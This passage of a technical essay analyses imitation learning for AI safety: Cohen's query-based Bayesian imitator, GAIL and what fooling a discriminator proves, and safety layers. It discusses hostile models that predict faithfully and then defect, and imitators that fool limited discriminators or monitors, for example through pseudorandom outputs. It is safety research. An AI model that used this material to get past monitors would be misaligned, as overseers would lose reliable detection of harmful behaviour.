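This amplification disappears if the class contains the demonstrator, but researchers disagree about whether that is a reasonable assumption when the demonstrator is a person. Cohen (2021) defends it in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a forum post about the Bayesian imitator. A system that tries to model the whole world has to model the computer it runs on, and a computer can hardly contain a complete model of itself. An imitator only needs to model the demonstrator, and Cohen argues that it "can just be bigger than the demonstrator".

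But a larger class needs more data. In a comment on the post, Christiano guessed that a correct model of a person would have a prior probability below 2 to the power of −10¹⁴, which corresponds to a description of about 10¹⁴ bits. Under the version of Foster's bound that weights candidates by prior probability, a learner starting from nothing would need about 10¹⁶ recorded correspondences to reach a squared distance of 0.01. Christiano expected that the learner would first have to learn enough other facts to make the correct model much more probable. Training on text by other people might teach it some of these facts, but nobody has shown that it would teach enough of them.

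Demski (2021), in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, discusses an algorithm that keeps a list of the best hypotheses, perhaps a hundred, and makes a prediction only when they all agree. Its guarantee requires one trustworthy hypothesis on the list to always be correct, or at least as accurate as the others. Demski thinks this assumption is unrealistic because the world is so complex that "no realistic hypothesis has all the answers".

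In the discussion that followed, Demski gave the example of Sally, whose opinions about flowers, butter, salt and many other small things can't be predicted from one another. One model of Sally happens to be right about flowers and another about butter. If butter unexpectedly becomes important to her, the model that was right about flowers makes a run of bad predictions and may drop off the list. It would have stayed if flowers had come up instead. When one model is exactly right, it cannot fall far behind for long, but when every model is wrong about something, their order can keep changing forever. This matters for safety if the model that drops off was the only one on the list without hostile aims.

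Cohen replied that an intelligent learner would keep generating new hypotheses, and that it is easy to combine a model that is right about butter with one that is right about flowers. There is also no reason to expect the trustworthy models to be the unlucky ones, since for each gap in knowledge there could be a trustworthy model and a hostile one that both have it. Cohen conceded that the assumption is realistic only "in theory", because nobody could compute every hypothesis simpler than a human brain.

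Demski also doubted that the computer can be left out of the model, since a person whom an imitator asks for help is responding to that computer. Cohen thought the computer would not be among the more important influences on what the person does. That is probably true for the sales representative at first, but it becomes less true if the program takes over most of her work and she sees only the messages it could not answer.

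The reply to Demski seems strongest when there are only a few separate facts. Twenty independent yes-or-no facts about Sally have about a million combinations, so a learner that can keep only a hundred models will usually have none that is right about all twenty. It can add the right combination once the facts have come up, but a guarantee must also cover the time before that.

Vanessa Kosoy, who develops the learning theory infra-Bayesianism, suggested in the comments on Cohen's post that a hypothesis need only describe the parts of reality that the available computing power can model. Such a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions that agree on the parts it describes and may differ on everything else. For example, a model of the representative could rule out her ever disclosing one client's prices to another and leave open how she greets people. This partial model could be exactly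 true even if no complete model of her is exactly true.

This would suit the safety argument, which requires the model to be right about bad events but not about greetings. However, an imitator has to write some greeting, and a hypothesis that allows several distributions does not determine which one to use. Kosoy wrote that some details of the theory remained to be worked out and that a practical algorithm was still far off. Christiano was "fairly uncertain" that the approach would work.

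## What fooling a discriminator proves in adversarial imitation

Log-loss training scores an imitator on recorded actions. In adversarial imitation, the imitator chooses its own actions and learns to fool a discriminator that tries to tell them from the demonstrator's. Training has succeeded when the discriminator can do no better than guess. The imitator's closeness to the demonstrator then depends on which differences the discriminator could have found.

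### How generative adversarial imitation works

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, adapted the idea from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces pictures and another tries to tell them from real ones. In their method, GAIL, training repeats three steps:

1. The imitator acts in the environment, which yields a record of each situation s and the action a that it took there.
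2. The discriminator D gives a number between 0 and 1 to each such pair, from both the imitator and the demonstrator. Training pushes the numbers up for the imitator's pairs and down for the demonstrator's.
3. A reinforcement learning step changes the imitator's policy to reduce the total of ln D(s, a) over the rest of the trajectory.

Because that total includes later steps, the imitator learns to avoid actions that lead to situations the demonstrator never gets into. However, it has to practise, so the software company would need real clients for the program to write to, or a good simulation of them. Ho and Ermon's imitators needed about as much practice as reinforcement learning with a known reward.

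The whole procedure looks for a policy that minimises, and a discriminator that maximises,

E_imitator[ln D(s, a)] + E_demonstrator[ln(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π)

H(π) is the policy's entropy, which measures how varied its choices are. Ho and Ermon set the entropy weight λ to zero in all but one of their tasks.

The discriminator judges single pairs, so what it compares is each policy's *occupancy measure*, which records how often the policy reaches each situation and takes each action there:

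ρ(s, a) = π(a | s) · Σₜ γᵗ · P(situation s at step t)

The discount γ is slightly below 1 and gives later steps less weight. The best possible discriminator scores each state–action pair by the imitator's share of the combined occupancy, ρ_imitator / (ρ_imitator + ρ_demonstrator). With this discriminator and λ = 0, the objective equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, apart from a constant. The divergence is 0 if the measures are identical and 2 ln 2, or about 1.39, if they do not overlap. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) restates this result and its condition that the discriminator can be any function of the pair. Each occupancy measure belongs to only one policy, so an imitator that matched the demonstrator's measure exactly would have the same policy.

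Ho and Ermon compared GAIL with behaviour cloning on nine simulated control tasks. On the hardest task, running with a humanoid body, behaviour cloning never got above 60 per cent of the demonstrator's performance, while GAIL matched the demonstrator at every dataset size they tried. Behaviour cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on a simple reaching task.

### How little a rare catastrophe changes the score

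Suppose an imitator does something catastrophic in one trajectory out of a million, its demonstrator never does, and the two are otherwise identical. Let an ideal discriminator judge whole trajectories. It gives the catastrophe a 1, since only the imitator could have caused it, and gives everything else almost exactly one half. If p is the probability of the catastrophe, the Jensen–Shannon divergence comes to about

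p · ln 2 = 0.0000007

If the imitator also opened 51 per cent of its correspondences with "Hello", compared with the demonstrator's 50 per cent, this would add 0.0001, about 140 times as much as the catastrophe adds. Training would therefore put far more pressure on the imitator to correct its greeting than to avoid the catastrophe.

The imitator minimises the average of ln D, which is 0 for the catastrophe and −0.69 for any ordinary trajectory. The catastrophe is only 0.69 worse than normal behaviour, and it happens once in a million trajectories. A change in policy that lowered the average ln D of ordinary trajectories by a millionth would more than make up for it. In theory, AIRL, which minimises reverse KL, has no such limit on how heavily it penalises a trajectory. But its discriminator is trained on samples, and 10,000 trajectories have only a 1 per cent chance of containing the catastrophe.

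If the demonstrator almost never causes the event, a guarantee that the Jensen–Shannon divergence is at most δ limits p, the learner's probability of causing it, to about 1.44δ. For δ = 0.01 the limit is 0.014. As with total variation, the guarantee does not rule out probabilities below the limit.

The limit can be weaker still when the discriminator judges single pairs, as in GAIL. Suppose a leak of confidential prices always comes in the last of fifty replies, so that it affects only one pair in fifty. If every reply has equal weight, a divergence of 0.01 between occupancy measures would allow a leak in 72 per cent of correspondences. An earlier leak would be easier to detect if each situation included the full history, because every later pair would contain the leak.

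### What a limited discriminator can miss

Real discriminators are networks of limited size. For a class F of discriminators with scores between 0 and 1, the distance they can detect between distributions P and Q is

d_F(P, Q) = the largest value of |E_P[D] − E_Q[D]| for any D in F

If F contains every possible function, this distance is total variation. Xu, Li and Yu (2020) point out in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* that if F contains only constants, the distance is always zero, however bad the imitator is.

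Much larger classes of discriminators can also miss large differences. Suppose the representative sends clients one of 3,800 valid account numbers, which a bank assigned at random from ten billion possibilities, while the imitator makes up numbers at random from the same ten billion. Suppose also that the class consists of a million discriminators, fixed before the bank assigned the numbers. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, the chance that a given discriminator's average score on the valid numbers differs by more than 0.05 from its average on all numbers is about one in a hundred million, so the chance that this happens for any of the million is about 1 per cent. Almost certainly, then, no discriminator in the class detects a distance above 0.05, although nearly every number the imitator sends is wrong and total variation is almost exactly 1.

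Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, prove a version of this for neural networks. If a discriminator has k parameters, then, leaving out constants, it cannot detect a distance above ε between a distribution and a list of about

k · ln(k/ε) / ε²

random samples from it. Giving the discriminator more data does not help, because its size is what limits it. For a million parameters and an ε of 0.1, the list needs about 1.6 billion entries. A large network could therefore memorise 3,800 account numbers. The theorem only guarantees a blind spot when behaviour depends on more arbitrary detail than the network can hold.

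Arora and colleagues had in mind the reverse of the account-number example, a generator that only repeats a fixed list of samples. Such an imitator would lack variety, but everything it wrote would be something the demonstrator had written. However, the distance is the same in both directions, so the theorem applies equally to an imitator that mostly does things the demonstrator never does.

An unlimited discriminator could memorise the recordings and then distinguish them perfectly from fresh samples, even when both come from the same distribution. Arora and colleagues show this for a bell-shaped distribution in many dimensions, where the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the distribution and any practical number of samples takes its largest possible value. *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017) describes the resulting tradeoff. A distance of zero means that the distributions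 are the same if combinations of the discriminators can approximate every bounded continuous function, but the distance measured on samples is guaranteed to be close to the true one only if the set of discriminators is small.

### Imitators that fool every practical discriminator

Cryptography suggests that a small imitator could fool a much larger discriminator without learning the demonstrator's distribution. A *pseudorandom generator* expands a short string of random bits, the seed, into a longer string that no efficient test can tell from a truly random one. A generator that expands a 100-bit seed into 200 bits can produce at most 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2²⁰⁰ possible strings, or fewer than one in 10³⁰. If an imitator used this generator to copy a demonstrator who writes random strings, the total variation distance between their distributions would be almost 1, but efficient discriminators could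 do no better than guess.

*Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) extends this to neural networks. The proof assumes that *local* generators exist, in which each output bit depends on only a fixed number of seed bits, so a shallow network can compute them. It uses them to construct small networks whose output no polynomial-size discriminator can tell from the target, although the two distributions are far apart. The result also covers continuous data such as images, provided the target is not concentrated on a few points.

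This theorem holds even when the discriminator is much larger than the imitator and both have enough data. It also holds when another network of practical size can reproduce the target exactly, a condition called realizability. Realizability makes Foster's guarantee possible for log-loss training, but it is not enough in adversarial training, because an imitator far from the target can score practically as well as a perfect one.

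The roles can be reversed here too. If the demonstrator's strings come from the pseudorandom generator and the imitator's are truly random, no efficient discriminator can tell them apart, but almost all of the imitator's strings are ones the demonstrator would never write.

The theorem assumes that such pseudorandom generators exist, which is unproved and would imply that P ≠ NP. Cryptographers widely believe it, and the leading candidate, proposed by Oded Goldreich, has withstood many kinds of attack. Chen and colleagues also trained neural networks to recognise that generator's output, without success. But their construction puts the generator into the imitator by hand, and there is no obvious reason why ordinary training would produce one. The theorem is therefore a reason not to treat a fooled discriminator as proof that the imitator is close to the demonstrator, but it is not evidence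 that trained imitators are usually far away.

### Guarantees for rewards that the discriminators can express

The positive theorems mostly bound how far the imitator falls short of the demonstrator in reward. Xu, Li and Yu prove a bound of this form:

shortfall ≤ ‖r‖ · effective horizon · (approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error)

The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), which is 50 steps when the discount γ is 0.98. The three errors come from the limits of the policy class, the finite sample and imperfect training. The theorem requires the true reward to be a constant plus a weighted sum of discriminators in the class, and ‖r‖ is the smallest total weight such a sum can have.

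To apply the theorem to leaks, let the reward be −1 for a reply that leaks prices and 0 otherwise. If one of the discriminators detects leaks, ‖r‖ is at most 1. If detecting a leak requires three times one discriminator minus twice another, ‖r‖ can be as high as 5. If no combination detects leaks, the theorem gives no bound on leaks. The theorem covers only events that the discriminators can express, whereas a bound on total variation covers every event. A richer class of discriminators covers more events and can reduce ‖r‖, but it increases the estimation error.

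The estimation error is also far too large for rare events. If the discriminators' scores lie between −1 and 1, one part of the error is 12√(ln(2/δ)/m), where m is the number of recorded pairs and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. With a million pairs and a δ of 1 per cent, this part alone is 0.028. Reducing it to one in a million would take about 8 × 10¹⁴ pairs. A sharper proof might need far fewer, but any learner needs about a million recordings to rule out an event of that frequency.

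Xu, Li and Yu emphasise that their bound grows linearly with the effective horizon, while the corresponding bound for behaviour cloning grows with its square. In their experiments, with three demonstrations per task, behaviour cloning fell behind GAIL as the horizon grew. Foster's later analysis of log-loss training removed much of the difference between the bounds for policy classes that contain the demonstrator's policy.

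In *Of Moments and Matching*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) treat imitation as a game in which the discriminator looks for a reward that the demonstrator earns and the imitator does not. If the imitator keeps the discriminator's advantage to at most ε per step, its total reward over T steps falls short of the demonstrator's by at most 2εT. They also show that a shortfall of εT can occur. In their example, the demonstrator walks near a cliff and never steps off, while the imitator steps off at the start with probability ε and then stays at the bottom. If ε is 0.001 and T is 50, the average loss is 0.05, because 999 out of 1,000 runs go perfectly.

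A more recent result identifies what the imitator gains from practice in the environment. Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, study a method that learns how the environment responds and at the same time searches a class R of rewards for the one on which the imitator does worst. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the number of demonstrations it needs is

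σ² · ln(number of rewards in R) / ε²

Here σ² is the variance of the demonstrator's total reward, and ε is the acceptable shortfall. Foster's bound for varied demonstrators has the same form, with the number of policies in place of the number of rewards. The logarithm is about 11 million for the network with a million 16-bit weights, but only 13.8 for a list of a million rewards. Practice can therefore greatly reduce the number of demonstrations needed, but the guarantee covers only the rewards on the list. The guarantee also requires the true reward, the demonstrator's policy and the environment's real behaviour to be in the classes the method considers.

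### A demonstrator who tries to be imitated

Christiano saw adversarial training as a way to avoid the problem of the block-stacking robot, which could copy only the person's failures. Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* sets out a game between Hugh, a human, Arthur, the imitator, and Eva, the discriminator. Arthur tries to pass for Hugh. Hugh always completes the task, but tries to pass for Arthur as far as that allows. With the blocks, Hugh would slow down and take ten seconds, so Arthur could copy a success.

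The game ends when Eva, the discriminator, cannot tell Arthur, the learner, from Hugh, the human demonstrator, or when one of the players is stuck. Arthur can learn a task this way if it and Hugh can both do the task in ways that Eva cannot tell apart. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, the method fails even though both can move. A companion essay on Arbital gives the example of a video game in which Hugh sometimes collects a star and Arthur cannot learn to. Eva may then treat collecting stars as a sign of the human, and Arthur may waste effort chasing them and score badly. Hugh can fix this by no longer collecting stars. Eva also has to train against all of Arthur's past strategies, since otherwise Eva and Arthur could cycle through the same strategies forever.

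Christiano finds some reassurance in Eva's judgments. Hugh is very unlikely to do anything catastrophic, so if Eva can recognise a catastrophic action, it can treat that action as evidence that Arthur made the decision. This gives Arthur an incentive to avoid catastrophes, and the system can also reject any action that Eva judges to be probably Arthur's.

The incentive exists but is very weak for rare events, as the calculation above shows. Rejecting individual actions seems much more promising, because a filter that can detect a catastrophic action stops it however rarely Arthur attempts it. But Eva would have to detect it without having seen an example in training. If neither Hugh nor Arthur has ever taken the action, both occupancies are zero, and the formula for the ideal discriminator gives 0/0. Training then does not determine Eva's score for that action, so the filter depends on how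 well Eva generalises from other cases.

### Fooling a judge or predicting the answer

The AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor compares adversarial training with scoring by log probability on Arbital. Suppose people always solve the Sudoku puzzles they are given and the imitator cannot. A discriminator can check the solutions, so the imitator's failure is obvious. With log probability, it is hard to tell a bad score from the best achievable one. An adversarial imitator also only has to produce answers, whereas scoring by log probability requires a model that can calculate how likely it was to give a particular answer, which may be hard for some behaviour that is easy to produce.

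An adversarially trained imitator's answers may differ from a person's in ways that matter but that the discriminator cannot detect. Log loss penalises such differences without a discriminator. If 90 per cent of an imitator's answers have some hidden feature that the person's answers never have, its average log loss rises by at least ln 10, or about 2.3. If only one answer in a thousand has the feature, the minimum rise is about 0.001.

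The pseudorandom strings show both sides of Taylor's comparison. When the demonstrator's strings come from the generator and the imitator writes random ones, the imitator's log loss is 139 per string, while the best possible is about 69. Log loss therefore detects the difference that discriminators miss, but someone who saw only the 139 couldn't tell that 69 was possible.

In all these schemes the discriminator receives the imitator's actions but not the computation that produced them. Some AI safety researchers think the actions are enough to catch the most alarming failures. The person being imitated would not take over the laboratory by force, so even a fairly weak discriminator would detect an imitator that tried. Subtler plans are harder to recognise from actions alone, but a discriminator with access to the imitator's internal state might still detect them, since recognising a plan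 should be no harder than devising it. In the pseudorandom case, a discriminator with access to the seed would identify the imitator immediately.

Others doubt that anyone will have such a discriminator in time. They also worry that training favours simple models and that a general planner may be simpler than a long table of human responses. An imitator that reproduces human behaviour by doing its own planning might match its demonstrator in familiar situations but act differently in new ones.

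### Adding a separate safety layer

If a danger is easy to define, a designer can rule it out directly instead of relying on the discriminator. Geiger and Straehle (2022), in *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning*, do this for an imitator of highway drivers. The network proposes an acceleration, and if it is unsafe, a *safety layer* replaces it with a nearby safe one. An acceleration is safe if some fallback manoeuvre, such as an emergency stop, could then avoid a collision whatever the other drivers did within their physical limits.

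The layer cannot check infinitely many accelerations, so it divides them into boxes and checks a few points in each. One version checks the centre. A small change in acceleration can only change the distance to other cars by a limited amount, so if the centre is safe by a wide enough margin, the whole box is safe. The system stores its last fallback manoeuvre and uses it if it finds no safe box. If there is a safe action at the start, the car stays safe throughout.

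Geiger and Straehle tested this on recordings of real traffic by replacing one driver with the imitator. These are the results for their simpler type of policy:

| Method | Share of runs with a crash or off the road | Average distance from the real driver's path |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| GAIL with a penalty for collisions | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| Safety layer added after training | 0.00 | 0.60 |
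| Safety layer used in training too | 0.00 | 0.59 |

Plain GAIL stayed closest to the human drivers' paths but crashed or left the road in 13 per cent of runs. Adding the safety layer prevented this, but the imitator's path was then about a quarter further from the real driver's.

In theory, it matters whether the layer is present during training. An imitator trained without it may end up somewhere it has never been, such as the hard shoulder, and not have learned how to return. Geiger and Straehle prove that its loss can then grow with the square of the horizon, whereas the loss grows only in proportion to the horizon if the layer is present from the start. In their experiment, training with the layer made very little difference.

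The guarantee depends on knowing how cars move and what other drivers can do. The experiment also ignored vehicles behind the imitator, because the imitator would not be to blame if they hit it. Dividing actions into boxes is practical only when an action consists of a few numbers, which is true of steering a car but not of writing an email.

The software company could still use a simpler check, such as blocking any email that contains a price from another client's file. This would work however rarely the imitator tried to send such an email. But someone has to decide in advance what the check should look for, and it would not stop an email that revealed the price indirectly.

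## A Bayesian imitator that asks the demonstrator when its models disagree

An imitator could avoid bad actions without recognising them if it acted only when it was confident that the demonstrator might do the same, and asked her otherwise. Cohen and colleagues designed such an imitator. It starts with no recordings and learns from her answers while it works, in an environment that never resets. They prove five theorems about it. The last limits how likely an event can become when the imitator takes over. The limits are extremely loose, but the design also has safety properties that do not depend on them.

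### How the imitator chooses a reply

The imitator starts with a finite or countable list of models of the demonstrator. Each model π is a complete policy with a prior weight w(π), and the weights sum to one. If the models are programs, the weight can halve with each extra bit of program length.

At some steps the imitator makes a *query*, which means that it hands the choice of action to the demonstrator. After a history h, the posterior weight of a model is

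w(π | h) ∝ w(π) × the product of π(a | history before a) over all queried actions a

The imitator's own actions do not enter the product because they are no evidence of what the demonstrator would do.

The imitator then ranks the models by posterior weight. A model belongs to the *top set* if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it. The designer chooses α, a number between 0 and 1, and no more than about 1/α models can qualify. For each action, the imitator takes the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives it:

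i(a | h) = min π(a | h), over the models π in the top set

These minimums usually sum to less than one. The remainder, θ = 1 − Σ i(a | h), is the probability of a query.

Suppose a client asks the sales representative's imitator about prices. There are two possible replies and three models, and α is 0.2.

| Model | Posterior weight | Price list | Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
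| C | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Model A qualifies automatically. Model B needs a weight of at least 0.2 × 0.90, or 0.18, and qualifies with 0.30. Model C needs at least 0.2 × 1.00, or 0.20, but has 0.10, so the top set is A and B. The lowest probability that either of these models assigns is 0.7 for sending the price list and 0.2 for offering a call. The imitator therefore sends the price list 70 per cent of the time, offers a call 20 per cent of the time, and asks the representative the remaining 10 per cent of the time.

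If the imitator asks and she offers a call, it multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model gave to a call. After rescaling, the weights are 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, and Model C now qualifies for the top set. If the same question came up again, the minimum probabilities would be 0.1 and 0.2, so the imitator would ask 70 per cent of the time. In a comment on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen notes that the top set does not necessarily shrink over time, although its members eventually agree.

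An ordinary Bayesian learner would average the models' predictions instead. If a model with one ten-thousandth of the weight predicted with probability 1 that the representative would do something terrible, the average would give that action a probability of at least one in ten thousand. Under the minimum rule, the imitator can't choose an action if any model in the top set gives it zero probability, so a bad model can only make the imitator ask the representative what to do.

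Cohen's post presents this as a defence against hostile models. Such a model might predict the representative accurately for months, gain a large posterior weight, and then make a false prediction when acting on it would do great damage. As long as her true policy is also in the top set, the false prediction only leads to a query. Cohen and colleagues sum up the imitator's principle as "Don't do anything I might never do" in the later paper on reward-maximising policies, which proposes this imitator as a base policy.

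### Keeping the true policy in the top set

The minimum rule gives no protection when the true policy is missing from the top set. If model C is the representative's true policy but the top set contains only A and B, the imitator sends the price list 70 per cent of the time without asking her and another 1 per cent after asking. She would have sent it 10 per cent of the time.

One of the five theorems bounds the chance of this. If w is the prior weight of the true policy, then

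probability that the true policy is in the top set at every step ≥ 1 − α/w

The guarantee covers an unlimited number of steps. The proof tracks the quantity 1/(posterior weight of the true policy), whose expected value never rises from one step to the next. In the worked example, if A is the true policy, the quantity starts at 1/0.60, or 1.67. If the imitator asks, the representative sends the price list with probability 0.8, which lowers the quantity to 1.46, or offers a call with probability 0.2, which raises it to 2.5. The average stays at 0.8 × 1.46 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 1.67.

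Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare the reciprocal of the true policy's posterior weight to the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from. Such a stock has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever rising a hundredfold, because otherwise buying it and selling when it did would make money on average. The true policy can leave the top set only if its posterior weight falls below α, which means that the reciprocal must rise from 1/w to more than 1/α. The chance of that is at most α/w.

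The bound on the posterior weight cannot be improved in general. Bengio and colleagues give an example with two hypotheses that differ only in the probabilities they assign to the first observation. The true hypothesis gives a particular outcome a probability of 1 per cent, and the other gives it 100 per cent. If that outcome occurs, the true hypothesis falls to little more than a hundredth of its prior weight, and later observations cannot restore it because both hypotheses predict them equally well.

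They also tested the top set in a small simulation, using it to block dangerous actions instead of to imitate anyone. An agent chose among ten slot machines, each of which exploded if it paid out more than a set amount. The agent could not use a machine that was too dangerous under any hypothesis in the top set, which was drawn from 1,024 hypotheses about the payouts. With α close to zero, the rule blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to one, it blocked few actions and the agent often died. The highest estimate of danger in the top set was at least as high as the true danger more often than the theory guaranteed. But for large α this was because of the safer machines, and the highest estimate was usually too low for a machine with a 50 per cent chance of exploding.

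### Why queries become rarer

An imitator that always asked would match the demonstrator perfectly and save her no work. The second theorem Cohen and colleagues need therefore limits querying:

expected sum of θ³ over all steps ≤ s, where s = (number of actions) × (24/w + 12) / α³

Since the sum is finite, θ must shrink towards zero, except in cases too rare to affect the average. The proof starts with an ordinary prediction problem in which the learner sees every outcome. For any n, the weighted average of the top n models has an expected total squared error of at most 6/w + 3 over all time. If a model holds at least a share α of that average's weight, its error is at most about 1/α times the errors of the averages with and without it. Squaring the error gives a factor of 1/α², and the top set can contain up to 1/α models, which gives the third factor of 1/α.

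The imitator's task is harder because it sees the demonstrator's choice only when it asks. If its models disagree enough that it asks with probability θ, the squared disagreement is θ², but the imitator has only a θ chance of learning from it, so the product is θ³.

A finite sum of cubes still allows infinitely many queries. If the query probability θ were 1/√t at step t, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, while the expected number of queries in the first million steps would be about 2,000. Under the theorem, the expected number can grow no faster than s^(1/3) · t^(2/3), so the expected share of steps with a query falls to zero, though perhaps slowly.

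The third theorem, on convergence, follows from the other two. While the true policy is in the top set, the minimum for each action can't exceed the demonstrator's own probability, which is written d(a) below. The differences between d(a) and i(a) therefore add up to exactly θ. In the worked example, with A as the true policy, they are 0.1 for the price list and 0 for a call, and θ is 0.1. A bound on θ is thus also a bound on the imitator's error:

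expected sum of (Σ |i(a) − d(a)|)³ over all steps ≤ s / (1 − α/w)

The expectation in the theorem is conditional on the true policy staying in the top set, so the theorem is of little use unless that is likely. The query bound is also of little use on its own, since an imitator that always sent the price list would never ask anything. An extremely small α makes the true policy almost certain to stay in the top set, but it also keeps many bad models there, so the imitator asks the demonstrator more often.

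### From one reply to a whole correspondence

The remaining two theorems compare whole trajectories. Both rest on a short calculation about a single step. The imitator's total probability for an action has two parts, because it may choose the action itself or ask the demonstrator, who then chooses it. While the true policy is in the top set,

i(a) + θ · d(a) ≤ d(a) + θ · d(a) = (1 + θ) · d(a)

In the worked example, the total probability of a call is 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.22, or 1.1 times the representative's 0.2. No action is ever more than twice as likely under the imitator as under the representative, and the two probabilities get closer as θ shrinks.

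Over a whole trajectory these factors multiply, so the imitator can make a trajectory at most (1 + θ₁)(1 + θ₂)…(1 + θ_t) times as likely as the demonstrator does. This calculation assumes that the environment's probabilities cancel, which requires the *fairness* condition that responses do not depend on who chose an action. For the demonstrator, this means answering a query as she would have if she had written all the earlier replies herself. The condition fails if the program answers clients in a second, the representative takes a day, and the clients react to the delay. It also fails if she answers queries more carelessly than her own mail.

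All the amplification comes from queries, even though the demonstrator makes the choice at each one. Suppose the representative takes a further five per cent off a client's price at random, half the time. The top set contains her true policy and a rival model that always gives the discount. The minimum probability across the two models is 0.5 for a discount and 0 for no discount, so the imitator gives the discount half the time and asks her the other half. She gives the discount in half of those queries. The client therefore gets a discount in 75 per cent of replies, compared with 50 per cent under her own policy.

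Twenty discounts in a row have a probability of about one in a million under the representative (0.5²⁰) and about three in a thousand under the imitator (0.75²⁰), so they are about 3,300 times as likely under the imitator. This assumes that α is small enough to keep her true policy in the top set throughout. If she refused a discount once when asked, the rival model would be eliminated, but in this event she never refuses, so each of her answers raises the rival's posterior weight.

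An initial training period nearly removes the effect. If the representative writes the first twenty replies herself, the rival survives only if she happens to give a discount in all of them, which has a probability of one in a million. After that, the imitator is only about 0.3 per cent more likely than she is to give twenty discounts in a row. Cohen and colleagues recommend such a period because the posterior weights at the end of it can serve as the prior weights in the theorems, and the true policy's weight could by then be much larger. That weight grows quickly if the models make sharply different predictions, but slowly if many models each differ from the true policy at only one step.

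The fourth theorem turns the one-step inequality into a bound on reverse KL. Each step contributes at most ln(1 + θ), which is less than θ, so the divergence over t steps is limited by the expected number of queries:

KL(imitator‖demonstrator) ≤ s^(1/3) · t^(2/3) / (1 − α/w)² − ln(1 − α/w)

Both distributions are again conditional on the true policy staying in the top set. Because t^(2/3) grows more slowly than t, the average divergence per step tends to zero. But the total divergence is what matters for a bad event, and the bound on it keeps growing. When Christiano asked how much data would reduce the divergence between trajectory distributions to a chosen level, Cohen replied that the bound does not approach zero, however much data there is.

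The fifth theorem deals with bad events directly. Let q be the demonstrator's probability of causing the event within t steps, and let p be the imitator's probability of causing it while the true policy stays in the top set. One difficulty is that the event might happen mainly in correspondences with unusually many queries, like the twenty discounts. An average of s over all correspondences allows an average of s/p within an event of probability p. The expected number of queries within the event is then at most (t²s/p)^(1/3), and the one-step inequality gives

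q ≥ p · exp(−(t²s/p)^(1/3))

Solving this for p, with x = t²s/(27q), leads to the published form:

p ≤ t²s / [ln x − 3 ln ln(1 + x^(1/3))]³

As q tends to zero, the upper bound on p does too, but only about as fast as 1/(ln 1/q)³. The KL bound alone would give a weaker one that shrinks as 1/ln(1/q). The imitator's full probability of causing the event can exceed p by up to α/w, because the true policy may drop out of the top set.

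### A test with three fussy clients

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the imitator with an imaginary luxury travel agency. The demonstrator has three clients who sometimes ask for a restaurant recommendation. For each request she makes four yes-or-no choices, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. Each client wants "yes" on each question with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and she has a perfect intuitive sense of these twelve probabilities. A client leaves if the recommendations so far are over a hundred times more likely under some other set of preferences than under the client's own. A client who always wants a Michelin star therefore leaves the first time a restaurant lacks one.

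The imitator had one model for each of the 3¹² (531,441) possible combinations of the twelve numbers, all with equal prior weight. It could make any of sixteen recommendations or do nothing, and α was 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it queried the demonstrator about 487 times per run, with a spread of about 53, and no client left during any run.

On most steps there is no request, and all the models agree that there is nothing to do. About 12,300 steps per run do include a request, so the imitator consulted the demonstrator on about 4 per cent of them and handled the rest alone.

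The imitator was cautious early in one run. After 1,000 steps, the leading model gave one recommendation for the second client a probability of 0.22. Another model, with about one four-millionth of the leading model's weight, gave it 0.11. With α at 10⁻¹⁴, this model was still in the top set, so the imitator used 0.11. The posterior weights that Cohen and colleagues report at this step imply that the imitator would have asked the demonstrator about 63 per cent of the second client's next requests.

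The experiment shows that the method can learn a small problem without querying the demonstrator too often, but it is weaker evidence about safety. By the rule of three, seeing no departures in 60 clients is compatible with a departure rate of up to 5 per cent per client. The list of models was also certain to contain the demonstrator's true policy, which is much harder to arrange when the demonstrator is a real person.

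### What the theorems certify at this scale

The constants from the experiment can go straight into the query theorem. With 17 actions, w = 1/531,441 and α = 10⁻¹⁴,

s = 17 × (24 × 531,441 + 12) × 10⁴² ≈ 2 × 10⁵⁰

A bound of 2 × 10⁵⁰ is uninformative here because θ never exceeds 1, so the sum of θ³ over 32,768 steps can't exceed 32,768 for any imitator, even one that always asks. In the experiment, the sum was almost certainly no more than about 487, the number of queries.

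Some of this excess is easy to remove. One factor of 1/α in the proof allows for 10¹⁴ models in the top set, but only 531,441 exist. Using the smaller number would lower the bound to about 10⁴². A larger α would also help, but α has to stay well below w for the true policy to reliably stay in the top set. Even at α = w, where the top-set theorem no longer guarantees anything, s would be about 3 × 10²⁵. If α is a fixed fraction of w, s grows with the fourth power of 1/w, which Cohen and colleagues acknowledge is a weakness.

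The KL theorem has the same problem. While the true policy is in the top set, the one-step inequality limits the divergence to ln 2 (about 0.69) per step, however many queries are made. The theorem gives a tighter bound only after about 6 × 10⁵⁰ steps.

For the event theorem, setting p = 1 in the inequality above shows that the limit on p falls below 1 only if

q < exp(−(t²s)^(1/3))

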